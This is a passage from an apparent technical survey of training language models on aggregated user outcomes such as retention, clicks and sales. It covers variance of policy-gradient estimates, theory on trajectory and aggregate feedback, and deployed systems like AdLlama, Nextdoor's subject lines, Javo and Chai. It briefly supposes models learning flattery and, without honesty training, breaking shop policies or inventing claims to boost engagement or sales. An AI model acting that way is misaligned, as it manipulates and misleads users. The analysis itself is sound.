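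This design assigns credit by experiment. If the groups differ only in one exchange, that exchange caused the difference in retention, either directly or through what it led to later. But the design requires thousands of people to reach the same point in the same conversation. Han and colleagues intend it for a character in a text-based game, where a scripted scene can ensure this. A general chatbot has few such points apart from its greeting and some very common questions.

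Sample size is a more serious obstacle. If one response raises retention from 20% to 20.1%, a test needs about 2.5 million users per arm to detect the difference, or 5 million users for a single preference. A service with 100 million users a week could collect 20 preferences a week if each user took part in one test a week. At that rate, it would take 32 years to collect one preference for each of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

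A company could also use comparisons that aren't statistically significant. With the same 5 million people, it could test 1,000 pairs of responses on 5,000 people each. The better response would then win only about 53.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from such noisy labels if the same features recur across many pairs, for example if responses that admit uncertainty win slightly more often than others. Han and colleagues lose this information because they discard results that aren't significant. Their preferences also record only which response won, so a gain of 0.1 points counts as much as a gain of 5 points.

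The evidence for the method is thin. Han and colleagues trained a small model to write product comments that would attract clicks. They plot the scores an emotion-rating network gave those comments, which became steadier during training. They also write that the click-through rate improved, but the experiment didn't follow real users over time, so it provides no evidence about retention.

### Crediting every response

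In the design by Han and colleagues, each person takes part in one experiment. But a language model normally samples each response at random, with probabilities set by its policy, so someone who reads 20 responses has already taken part in 20 small experiments, and the policy gradient can use all of them.

Its derivation starts from the probability of a user's whole history $h$ of prompts and responses:

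$$P(h\mid u,\pi_\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid u,h_{<t})\;\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_{<t},x_t)$$

The first factor describes the user's behaviour, including the decision to stop, and $h_{<t}$ stands for everything said before turn $t$. Only the second factor contains the model's weights $\theta$. The objective $J$ is the average outcome over all users and histories. Since the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm,

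$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,\nabla_\theta\log P(h\mid u,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the user's behaviour drop out because they don't contain $\theta$. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}[Z\,S],\qquad S=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_{<t},x_t)$$

$S$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make all the responses this person received more likely. The company can compute it from the stored conversation and the model, without a theory of why people come back. If the person returned, the update reinforces every response in the conversation, including the bad ones. Over many users, responses that don't affect retention are about equally common among those who return and those who don't, so their contributions cancel.

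Because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, $S$ is zero on average. The company can therefore subtract a constant $b$ from the outcome without biasing the estimate. With $N$ users and a record of what each one did, the estimate is

$$\hat g_{\text{user}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Z_i-b)\,S_i$$

The best simple choice of $b$ is close to the average retention rate, 0.2 for the invented chatbot, so that users who return push the weights one way and users who leave push them the other way. Let $\sigma_Z^2$ be the variance of the outcome, here $0.2\times 0.8=0.16$, and let $V$ be the average squared length of $S$. If any one conversation has only a small effect on whether its user returns, then

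$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_{\text{user}})\approx\frac{\sigma_Z^2\,V}{N}$$

As in an ordinary poll, ten times as many users reduce the variance by a factor of ten.

Now suppose the company has all the conversations but knows only the cohort's retention rate $\bar Z$. The corresponding estimate gives everyone the same outcome:

$$\hat g_{\text{cohort}}=(\bar Z-b)\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i$$

Each person's $S_i$ is now multiplied by a number that contains that person's own outcome and the outcomes of $N-1$ strangers. The strangers' outcomes have nothing to do with the responses this person received, so they average out to zero and the estimate remains unbiased. They do add noise. The variance of $\bar Z$ is $\sigma_Z^2/N$, and the variance of the sum of the $S_i$ is $NV$. Multiplying the two gives

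$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_{\text{cohort}})\approx\frac{\sigma_Z^2}{N}\times NV=\sigma_Z^2\,V$$

$N$ cancels out, so an average over 10,000 people gives an estimate as noisy as one from a single person whose outcome is known.

Even this result assumes a very accurate value for $b$. Any error in $b$ adds a term $(b-\bar p)^2NV$ to the variance, where $\bar p$ is the true average retention, and this term grows with the size of the cohort. For 10,000 users, an error of 0.4 percentage points doubles the variance, and leaving $b$ out makes the variance about 2,500 times as large. The company has to estimate $b$ from other users of the same model version, because using the cohort's own average would make $\bar Z-b$ zero.

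Suppose the chatbot ends half of its replies with a question, at random, and each question raises a user's chance of returning by 0.1 percentage points. Among people who read 20 replies, some will see 6 questions and others 14. With individual records, the company can compare these people and detect the effect with about 250,000 users. That is a twentieth of the 5 million needed to test a single response, because each person contributes 20 replies. With only cohort averages, the company needs about 250,000 cohorts of 10,000 people, because the average number of questions is almost exactly 10 in every cohort, which leaves little difference to compare.

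Cohort averages become useful again if the company creates the differences between cohorts itself. If the model always ends its replies with a question for one group and never does so for the other, retention will differ by two points, and about 6,300 users per group are enough to detect the difference. This is why evolution strategies give everyone in a group the same altered model. But the company can then test only one change with each pair of groups, whereas with individual records it can estimate the effects of many habits from the same users.

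Researchers in related fields have found the same limit. Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) prove in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* that, for a standard prediction problem, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the size of the groups over which the labels are averaged. Bagnell and Ng (2005) show in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that when a team of learning agents receives only one shared reward, the number of examples needed grows, in the worst case, roughly in proportion to the number of agents. When each agent can also use a reward from its own surroundings, the number can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the team's size.

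Even with individual records, 20 responses still share one outcome. $S$ is a sum over all 20, so $V$ grows roughly in proportion to the length of the history, and the credit each response gets includes noise from the other 19. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the equivalent problem among cooperating agents, where poor credit assignment makes the gradient noisier and learning slower.

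Delay is also a problem because the formula is valid only if the model being updated wrote the responses, and the company may have changed the model by the time seven-day retention is measured. It can correct for this by weighting each user's history by how much more or less likely the new model is to produce the same responses. But this weight is a product of ratios, one for each word fragment in every reply. Over 20 long replies, the weights can vary so much between users that a handful of them determine almost all of the update. The company can instead use the logs to train a reward model that scores each new response immediately, but the update then depends on that model's predictions.

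### Keeping outcomes attached to users

User-level logs avoid the loss from averaging because they pair each $Z_i$ with its $S_i$. The company needs the conversation, the later outcome and some identifier that links the two. This is usually easy for retention, since the company that runs the chatbot also sees who opens it again. If it reduces its data to one percentage before training, it discards the pairing for no statistical benefit.

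Purchases are different because they often happen in someone else's app or shop. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SKAN, Apple's system for reporting whether advertisements led to purchases or other wanted actions. To protect privacy, SKAN gives advertising companies only totals over many ad displays. Google proposed a similar system for Chrome and Android. A chatbot company that earned money by recommending products could likewise have every conversation on file but no record of which users bought something. It may also be unable to match retention to conversations if people use the chatbot without an account, or if it has promised to delete conversations after a week and wants to train on day-30 retention.

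It is sometimes possible to protect privacy without losing this information. The user-level estimate is the sum of $(Z_i-b)\,S_i$ over all users. If a system multiplies each person's outcome by that person's $S_i$ and releases only the sum, the company gets the precise estimate without seeing any individual's outcome. The sum can still reveal something about individuals, particularly in small groups, so it may need added noise. The shop or platform that knows about the purchase must also take part in the calculation, because the company can't reconstruct the sum from a conversion rate alone.

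## Recovering individual rewards from sums: what theory proves

The policy gradient gives every response in a conversation the same credit and relies on the errors cancelling over many users. A company could learn more from the same records if it could work out what each kind of response is worth. Theorists have found good solutions to some forms of this problem, but they depend on conditions that conversations with a language model often don't meet.

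### A case that works and two that fail

Suppose a chatbot gives only two kinds of response, A and B, and the company sees one score per session. A session with three A's and one B scores 5. A session with one A and three B's scores 7. If a session's score is the sum of what its responses are worth, then

$$3a+b=5,\qquad a+3b=7$$

and the only solution is $a=1$ and $b=2$. Nobody scored a single response, but the company now knows that B is worth twice as much as A.

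This fails if A and B always appear in the same proportion. A session with six A's and two B's scores 10, which only repeats the first equation. Values of 1 for A and 2 for B fit the data, but so do 0 and 5, and more sessions with the same mix can't rule out either pair. The company can still predict the score of any session with that mix, but not what happens when training changes it.

With noisy scores, nearly fixed proportions are almost as bad as fixed ones. Suppose each session has 40 responses, and half the sessions contain 30 A's and 10 B's. If the other half contain 10 A's and 30 B's, the two values are easy to separate. If the other half contain 29 A's and 11 B's, the company needs about 700 times as many sessions to estimate the value of B equally well.

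The calculation also fails if effects don't add. Suppose users like variety, so that a session with two A's and two B's scores 9, while the values $a=1$ and $b=2$ predict 6. A company that had seen only the first two sessions couldn't detect this. It would train the chatbot to give B every time, expecting a score of 8, when an even mix would have scored 9.

### Scores for whole conversations

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) turns the solvable case into a general method. At each of a conversation's $H$ steps, the system is in one of a limited number of situations and chooses one of a limited number of actions. Each of the $M$ possible situation-action pairs has an unknown average reward. After the conversation, the learner sees which pairs occurred and the sum of their rewards.

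Let $c_i$ be the list of how often each pair occurred in conversation $i$, and let $Z_i$ be that conversation's total score. The learner estimates the list of rewards $r$ by least squares:

$$\hat r=\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i c_i Z_i$$

The small constant $\lambda$ makes the calculation possible even when the data don't determine the answer, but the result can then be badly wrong. In the example with fixed proportions, a very small $\lambda$ gives $a=1.5$ and $b=0.5$, so the worse response appears better.

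The learner therefore has to seek out informative conversations. The algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward of each possible policy, which leads it to try combinations it knows little about. Efroni and colleagues measure its success by regret, here the total reward lost over $n$ conversations compared with always following the best policy. Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most on the order of

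$$M H\sqrt{n}$$

The average loss per conversation thus shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as it would if the learner received every reward separately. This version is too slow to compute in practice. A faster one, which adds random noise to the estimates instead of a bonus, has a bound $\sqrt M$ times as large. Both require a known model of how each action changes the situation, but Efroni and colleagues also give a version that learns this model.

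The method recovers average rewards, not what a particular response contributed on a particular day. It also needs a complete record of each conversation. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Zhuo and colleagues that worst-case regret grows exponentially with episode length when the learner has no such record and sees only each episode's total reward. A company that deletes its conversations before the outcomes arrive faces this problem.

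### One yes or no per conversation

Retention is a yes or a no, so it can't be a plain sum of what 20 responses are worth. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study this kind of signal. They describe each episode $h$ by a known list of $d$ features, $\phi(h)$, and assume that the chance of success follows a logistic curve:

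$$P(Z=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\phi(h)}}$$

The learner has to discover the weights $w$. Its regret again grows as $\sqrt n$, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of features, situations and actions and by $\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ measures how flat the curve can get. If the weights can be large, $\kappa$ can be exponentially large. The best policy may also need to remember the whole episode, because the value of the next response depends on how close the user already is to saying yes. Chatterji and colleagues can guarantee fast computation only under further conditions, including that the features are sums over the steps.

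The flatness matters because a label that almost always comes out the same carries little information. Suppose each of 20 responses adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a yes, the quantity $w\cdot\phi(h)$. The total is 10, so the answer is yes 99.995% of the time, and one bad response hardly changes that. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, ask what happens if the learner instead gets a label for each of $m$ equal segments of the episode. They prove that the regret contains a factor of about

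$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. In the example, dividing the conversation into four segments reduces this factor from 148 to 3.5. Their lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth.

When the signal is a sum instead of a yes or no, the number of segments has almost no effect on regret. Liu and colleagues extend both results from small tables of situations to problems where rewards are a linear function of $d$ known features. For sums, the best achievable regret is then about $d\sqrt{Hn}$, whether the learner sees one total per episode or 20. Their algorithm achieves this by choosing policies that make even the least visible combination of features show up in the data, much as a company would choose the 30–10 and 10–30 sessions over the 30–10 and 29–11 ones. They also let the learner choose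 where to divide each episode, and find no substantial benefit over equal segments.

A chatbot company could easily get segments by splitting a month into four weekly records of who came back. The gain would depend on how lopsided the outcome is. One label gives $p(1-p)$ of information about the log-odds, where $p$ is the chance of a yes. At 20% retention this is 0.16, not far below the maximum of 0.25, so the exponential factor matters little, but for a purchase that one user in a thousand makes, it is about 0.001.

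### Effects that do not add up

A company that trains on old logs can't choose what to try next, as an online learner can. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse this case and find that if rewards add, having only one label per conversation increases the data needed by a manageable amount. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, a learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ conversations of $H$ responses each, provided the logs contain enough examples of what the best policy would do. The known lower bound with a reward for every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller by a factor of about 20 for conversations of 20 responses. Knowing only which of two conversations did better gives a similar rate.

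Learning from one label per conversation is much harder if a conversation succeeds only when every step succeeds. Suppose that at each step one of two actions is right, and the logs come from a chatbot that chose at random. With 20 steps, only about one conversation in a million gets everything right. All the others are labeled 0, whether they contain one mistake or 20. Ren and Xie prove that with $H$ steps, a learner may need more than $2^{H-2}$ conversations to do reasonably well, which is about 262,000 for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40. If every step had its own label, a handful of conversations would be enough to find the right actions.

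They measure the general difficulty with a coefficient that compares two differences:

$$\kappa_\mu=\sup_{r\neq r'}\frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}\big[(r_h-r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(R(r)-R(r'))^2\big]}$$

The numerator measures how much two candidate sets of rewards, $r$ and $r'$, disagree about individual steps. The denominator measures how much they disagree about the outcomes $R$ of the conversations in the logs. If two candidates disagree about the steps but predict the same outcomes, the coefficient is infinite. This happens in the example with fixed proportions, where values of 1 and 2 predict the same scores as values of 0 and 5. The coefficient therefore accounts for both ways the simple calculation can fail: too little variation in the data, and a rule for combining rewards that hides the individual steps.

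Learning from only the total reward can be hard even with just two steps. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a family of two-step problems with $d$ features that require about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when there is a reward after each step. With only the total, every algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$. The rewards do add in these problems, but each is a non-linear function of the features, which makes learning from the total as hard as searching for a reward that is zero for most options.

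Chen and colleagues' positive result covers a wide range of reward functions, including non-linear ones. The number of episodes needed depends on coverability, which is low if a single dataset can represent everything that any policy under consideration would encounter. When coverability is low, learning from outcomes takes only about $H$ times as many episodes as learning from step-by-step rewards. They name language-model training as an application, since people judge whole outputs rather than single words.

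They also warn that, in their setting, a learner that follows the usual recipe of fitting a reward model first and then optimising against it can get stuck. Errors in the reward model can lead the learner to act in ways that never produce the data needed to correct them, and in the worst case it never finds a good policy. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating the rewards and the long-term value of actions together.

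### Rewards that arrive late and without labels

So far the learner has been told which conversation each score belongs to. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies a setting without this information. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner picks one of $K$ options, such as advertisements. Each choice earns a reward after a random delay. At the end of every round, the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrived in that round, with no record of which choices earned them.

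The solution is to choose the same option many times in a row. Suppose the average delay is $D$ rounds and the learner sticks to one option for $n$ rounds. Some rewards from the previous option arrive during this block, and some of the block's own rewards arrive after it ends. If each reward is between 0 and 1, this changes the block's total by at most $D$ on average, and the estimated reward per round by at most $D/n$. If the previous option was almost as good, its late rewards nearly replace the ones the block loses, so the error is even smaller. After each set of blocks, the algorithm drops the options that are clearly worse and tests the rest for longer.

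This makes delay surprisingly cheap. Suppose an option is worse than the best one by $\Delta$ per round. Even with immediate feedback, the learner needs roughly $\log(T)/\Delta^2$ rounds to tell the difference from noise. To make the spillover smaller than the difference, it needs roughly another $D/\Delta$ rounds. Each of these extra rounds costs $\Delta$, so the delay costs about $D$ per option however small the difference is. The total regret is on the order of

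$$\sqrt{KT\log K}+KD$$

The second term doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Joulani and colleagues had earlier proved essentially the same bound for delayed rewards that arrive with labels, so losing the labels worsens the bound very little.

The learner must know the average delay, and to get exactly this bound it must also know a limit on the longest delay, which can't be too large. If it knows only the average, the second term gains a factor of $\log T$. The delays must be independent of one another, and the options' average rewards must not change. The learner must also choose which options are played. Pike-Burke and colleagues write that assigning credit would be "hopeless in a passive learning setting" without more information. In simulations with two options that paid 0.5 and 0.6 on average, the regret after 250,000 rounds was a constant multiple of the regret with labelled rewards,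 as the theory predicts.

*Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption of stable rewards. An adversary fixes the losses in advance, in any pattern, and spreads the loss from each choice over the current round and up to $d$ later ones. The learner again sees only sums. It repeats each choice for a block of at least $2d+1$ rounds, so that the last $d+1$ contain losses from that choice alone. It also randomizes the length of the blocks, which prevents the adversary from placing large losses at their beginnings.

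The regret is now about $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better. With labelled delays it would be about $\sqrt{(d+K)T}$, and with no delay $\sqrt{KT}$. With ten options and effects that spread over seven days ($K=10$, $d=6$), the learner needs about 1.6 times as many days to reach the same average loss per day as with immediate feedback if the rewards are labelled, and 7 times as many if they aren't. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) describes the same contrast for labelled rewards. The regret added by delay keeps growing with time when an adversary sets the losses, but not when they are stable.

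Under both results, delay can still do harm in the short run. Zhang and colleagues show that in Spotify's case, where the final reward takes 60 days to arrive, regret can't become small before then unless earlier signals are informative.

### From a cohort's rate to its members

Blocks separate options over time. A company may instead have many cohorts of users, with every conversation but only one return rate for each cohort, and want to predict which users came back. Statisticians call this learning from label proportions and call each group a bag. Political analysts face the same problem when they know how each district voted but not how any individual voted.

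Suppose a bag contains ten users, two of whom returned. A predictor can be trained with a bag-level loss, which compares the average of its ten predictions with 20%. Any ten predictions that average 20% minimize this loss, even if they give the highest chances to the users who left. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note in their 2023 paper on label proportions that a model can predict the rates of bags well and still predict individuals very badly. An instance-level loss instead compares each of the ten predictions with 20%.

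*Learning from Aggregate responses* (Javanmard, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that for squared errors, the instance-level loss equals the bag-level loss plus a penalty for predicting different outcomes within the same bag. The penalty makes the estimates steadier but biased. In random bags of ten, each person accounts for only a tenth of the bag's rate, so under the instance-level loss, a habit that raises a person's chance of returning by 10 percentage points will appear to raise it by only one. The bag-level loss doesn't have this bias in the paper's linear model, but it needs at least as many bags as features. With 1,000 features and bags of 10,000, that means at least 10 million users. Training with the instance-level loss can still give better predictions when the outcomes are mostly noise.

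Multiplying by the size of the bag undoes the dilution, and the 2023 method does essentially this. But it also magnifies the noise, so the variance of its estimate from one bag grows in proportion to the bag's size $k$. Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, first published in 2025, remove this growth. For a yes-or-no outcome $y$, any loss has the form $f_1(x)+y\,f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ depend only on the model's prediction for a person with features $x$. Only the second part involves the unknown outcomes, and its average is

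$$\mathbb{E}[y f_2]=p\,\mathbb{E}[f_2]+\operatorname{Cov}(y,f_2)$$

where $p$ is the overall rate. They estimate the covariance from a bag with rate $\alpha$ as

$$(\alpha-p)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}f_2(x_i)-k\,\mathbb{E}[f_2]\right)$$

Multiplying out this expression pairs each person's outcome with the $f_2$ of everyone in the bag. The pairs involving two different people average to zero, leaving the covariance. The first factor is typically about $1/\sqrt k$ in size and the second about $\sqrt k$, so their product doesn't grow with the size of the bag.

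Although the variance doesn't depend on bag size, each bag provides only about as much information as one labelled person, as with the policy gradient. A million users therefore give about 100,000 useful observations in bags of ten, but only about 100 in bags of 10,000.

The result also requires the bags to be random samples from the same population. The groups in an A/B test qualify if they all use the same model. Weekly cohorts don't, because events like exam week change both what people ask and whether they come back. Even perfect recovery would only give the company the equivalent of user-level records. It would know which conversations are associated with users returning, but not whether the chatbot's responses caused them to return, since people who write long messages may return more often whatever the chatbot tells them.

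### What carries over to language models

A company can treat a few model versions as the options in a bandit problem, and then most of the theory applies. It seldom needs to, because if it assigns users to versions at random and records who got which, its outcomes are labelled by version and it can test all the versions at once instead of in blocks. The results for unlabelled sums matter more when the company can't split the outcome by version, for example when it sees only a shop's total daily sales.

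Applied to individual responses, the method of Efroni and colleagues would need to estimate a value for every possible reply in every situation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are $10^{500}$ possible replies of 100 fragments. If the replies are grouped into ten kinds and there are 1,000 situations, $M$ is 10,000. Even then, for conversations of 20 responses, their bound guarantees an average loss below one point out of 20 only after 40 billion conversations, ignoring constants and logarithms. An actual learner might do much better than the guarantee.

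A more realistic approach is to assume that a reply's value depends on known features, such as its length, a closing question or an admission of uncertainty. If 100 such features determined the value of every reply, the bound of Liu and colleagues would require about 200,000 conversations for the same loss. But the guarantee assumes that the list of features is complete. Suppose flattery brings people back but isn't on the list, and tends to occur in replies that end with a question. The calculation will then attribute the effect to the questions, and the company will train the model to ask more questions. A neural network can find its own features, but it also can't separate two habits that always occur together.

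Additivity is doubtful in conversation, because a correction is valuable only if there was a mistake to correct, and one invented fact can ruin an hour of good advice. In principle, a company can always make the rewards add by defining the situation as everything said so far, which lets a reply's value depend on the whole history. But then almost no situation occurs twice, and there is nothing to average. A short description of the conversation that captures most of what matters would be more useful, but none of these theorems provides a way to find one. Additivity does hold approximately for the effects of very small changes to a model on the average outcome.

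Small policy changes also help with coverage. If a new policy makes each reply at most 5% more likely than the old policy did, any sequence of 20 replies becomes at most $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7, times as likely, so the old logs still represent the new policy fairly well. If the new policy can double the probability of any reply, the limit rises to $2^{20}$, or about a million. The drift penalty in ordinary training therefore also helps with coverage, although it limits the average change rather than the largest one.

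Most of the results also assume that users stay the same. In the trajectory models, each episode starts afresh, but a person who got bad advice in March brings that experience to a conversation in April. A company can treat each person's whole history as one episode, but then $H$ may be in the hundreds, and every bound grows with $H$. The results for adversarial losses allow the population to change in any way, but their guarantees are weaker, by an amount that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues calculate. They also compare the learner only with the best single option over the whole period. If one version is best for students in term time and another in the summer, a learner can meet the guarantee without learning to switch between them.

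## Language models already trained towards clicks and engagement

Several companies have used data on user behaviour to train or steer language models, and some have published live tests. They turn behaviour or judgments into labels on individual texts, and most of them train a reward model on those labels. The reward model can score a new text immediately, so training doesn't have to wait for users. None of these systems feeds a return rate directly into the policy gradient. The companies measure the cohort outcome at the end, using an A/B test to see whether the new version raised it.

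### Ranking texts by their clicks

Meta has a tool that rewrites advertisements. An advertiser types in a text, the tool suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five to run. The tool originally used a small Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, trained to imitate curated examples. Jiang and colleagues trained an improved version, AdLlama, on click-through rates.

The data came from tests that advertisers already often ran, comparing several human-written texts for one advertisement while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Jiang and colleagues took English texts with at least 2,000 views each and formed about 7 million pairs that differed only in wording. In each pair, they treated the text with the higher click-through rate as the preferred one. They could then follow the usual method for training on human ratings.

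Credit assignment is easy here because each score belongs to a single text, and viewers' personal reasons for clicking largely average out over thousands of people. One weakness is that Meta's system favours the versions of each advertisement that do best, so two texts may have reached slightly different kinds of audience.

Meta ultimately wanted conversions, but Jiang and colleagues describe using the click-through rate as a proxy because conversions per view were too sparse to train on. Suppose 3% of viewers click and 0.1% buy. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting a 10% relative difference between two texts takes about 52,000 views of each for clicks and 1.6 million for purchases.

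The reward model picked the better text in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is better than it looks because the labels are noisy. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and each gets 2,000 views, the better one will have the higher measured rate only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect judge would appear wrong on more than a third of such pairs. A weak reward model can still be useful if its errors are random and the features it scores highly attract slightly more clicks. Jiang and colleagues also tried a model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

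They then trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used the usual objective for tuning on ratings, including the drift penalty, and added a penalty for every word fragment. Without the added penalty, the advertisements tended to become too long.

The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Half had AdLlama and half had the imitation model it was trained from, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama ($p=0.0296$), rising from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for this increase. Comparing total clicks and views without adjusting for the advertisers' past performance gives rates of 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama, a 13% increase. The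 evidence that AdLlama raised click-through rates is fairly strong, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, though no more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. The extra variations also complicate the main result, because Meta's delivery system favours the best variation and had more to choose from. The test measured clicks, views and the number of advertisements, so it doesn't show whether anyone bought more.

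*Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, used the same kind of signal for email subject lines. Each email promotes one post, and the subject line used to be the post's opening words. ChatGPT wrote more informative subject lines, but fewer people clicked on them. For a post about a petition, ChatGPT's "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" got 56% as many clicks as the post's unfinished opening sentence.

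For each post, one group of users received the opening words and another received ChatGPT's line. If the click-through rates differed by more than 10%, the pair became a training example. The dataset excluded posts with fewer than 300 emails and contained about 50,000 examples. ChatGPT's line had the higher click-through rate in 40% of them. Many of the labels must have been wrong, because 300 emails produce only 15 clicks at a click-through rate of 5%. The reward model was 66.85% accurate, while always choosing the opening words would have been right about 60% of the time if the test pairs had the same mix.

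Nextdoor used best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates or collects several candidates and uses only the one with the highest score, without changing the language model's weights. ChatGPT wrote a line for each post, the reward model compared it with the post's opening words, and Nextdoor sent the higher-scoring option to everyone in the group. With ChatGPT's lines alone, users had 6.5% fewer sessions than with the opening words. Telling ChatGPT to extract a phrase from the post instead of writing its own reduced the loss to 2.8%. With the reward model added, sessions rose by 1% and weekly active users by 0.4%.

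Much of the reward model's value probably came from rejecting bad lines. It accepted only 37% of the ChatGPT lines that users preferred, but users did prefer 67% of the lines it accepted. Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on the winning lines. The reward model scored the small model's lines at least as high as the opening words in 84% of cases, but in 72% of those cases the line was identical to the opening words.

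Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) write in *Large Language Models for Social Networks*, a later paper from the company, that engagement tasks pose no evaluation challenge because engagement metrics provide the evaluation. That is true only if engagement is all the company wants from a subject line. One of the winning subject lines in the 2023 paper was "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car", for a post that opened with "Good morning neighbors."

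### From clicks to purchases

Training on purchases is more practical when each purchase can be traced to one decision. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks potential customers for human sales staff and learns from the results, but writes no text. In a 160-day A/B test in two provinces, conversions rose by 4.7% ($p=0.047$) and 8.7% ($p=0.002$). The product was an expensive durable good, so these gains amounted to only about two extra sales per salesperson.

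Sales conversations are harder to train on, because many replies come before the customer buys or leaves. One solution is to simulate the customers. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trains a seller by reinforcement learning in artificial markets, where simulated buyers have hidden valuations and the reward depends on the seller's surplus, its share of the gains from trade. Every negotiation then has a known result, but the results are only as realistic as the simulated buyers.

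*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent trained on real conversations. Its developers first trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to imitate the seller's side of commercial conversations. They then collected 190,000 pairs of seller replies from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the preferred reply came before progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. The developers trained the model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model.

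These labels assign credit by timing, so a customer who has already decided to buy will make almost any reply look effective. Matching the pairs on the state of the conversation reduces this problem, but it can't account for anything the customer didn't write. Only 17.4% of the conversations in the training corpus had a recorded outcome.

From May to September 2026, the company tested Javo on 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites. Some visitors had no agent, some had Javo, and some had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same interface, tools and product data. On 20 of the sites, another group could chat with human staff. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among visitors who started a chat, conversion was 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2. This comparison is fair even though it leaves out everyone who didn't chat,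 because both agents opened with the same greeting and visitors decided whether to write before either model had produced anything.

The revenue figures are harder to accept. Tannenbaum also reports 16.9% more revenue per visitor with Javo than with GPT-5.2. Combined with Javo's 10.0% gain over no agent, this implies that the GPT-5.2 agent brought in about 6% less than no agent. Only 8% of visitors chatted with either agent. Unless Javo's customers also placed larger orders, those 8% would have to account for nearly four fifths of all revenue to produce a 16.9% difference. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and the study had no independent statistical review.

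The field test also doesn't show how much the outcome labels contributed, because GPT-5.2 differs from Javo in other ways too. A test with simulated customers gives some indication. On a ten-point scale, the original Qwen model scored 5.73, imitating sales conversations raised the score to 6.51, and the complete training raised it to 7.01. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitation.

Javo's training included 34,000 examples that taught it not to invent discounts or make claims absent from the catalogue. In the same set of tests, a version trained on the outcome labels without these examples sold slightly better, at 7.13, but had a 58% success rate on a test of following a shop's policies, compared with 73% for Javo and 65% for the original model. In the field, auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's replies and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's, and customers who bought through Javo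 returned no more goods than others. If these figures hold up, developers can train an agent towards sales without making it less honest, provided they also train it for honesty.

### What users do next in a chat

An ordinary chat may not lead to a purchase, and no two users read the same text. Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters, dealt with this in 2023 by labelling each response with what the user did next. Chai Research, the company behind the app, called day-30 retention its "north star" and used average conversation length as an approximation that was easier to measure.

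The app served over 70 million responses a day, and what users did next supplied the labels. Users asked for a new version of about 20% of the responses, edited 3% and gave star ratings to 1%. About 6 million responses a day were the last in their conversation. Irvine and colleagues trained small reward models, most with 124 million parameters, to predict such events. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model, then wrote four candidate responses at each turn, and the user saw the one with the highest score. As at Nextdoor, the chatbot's weights didn't change.

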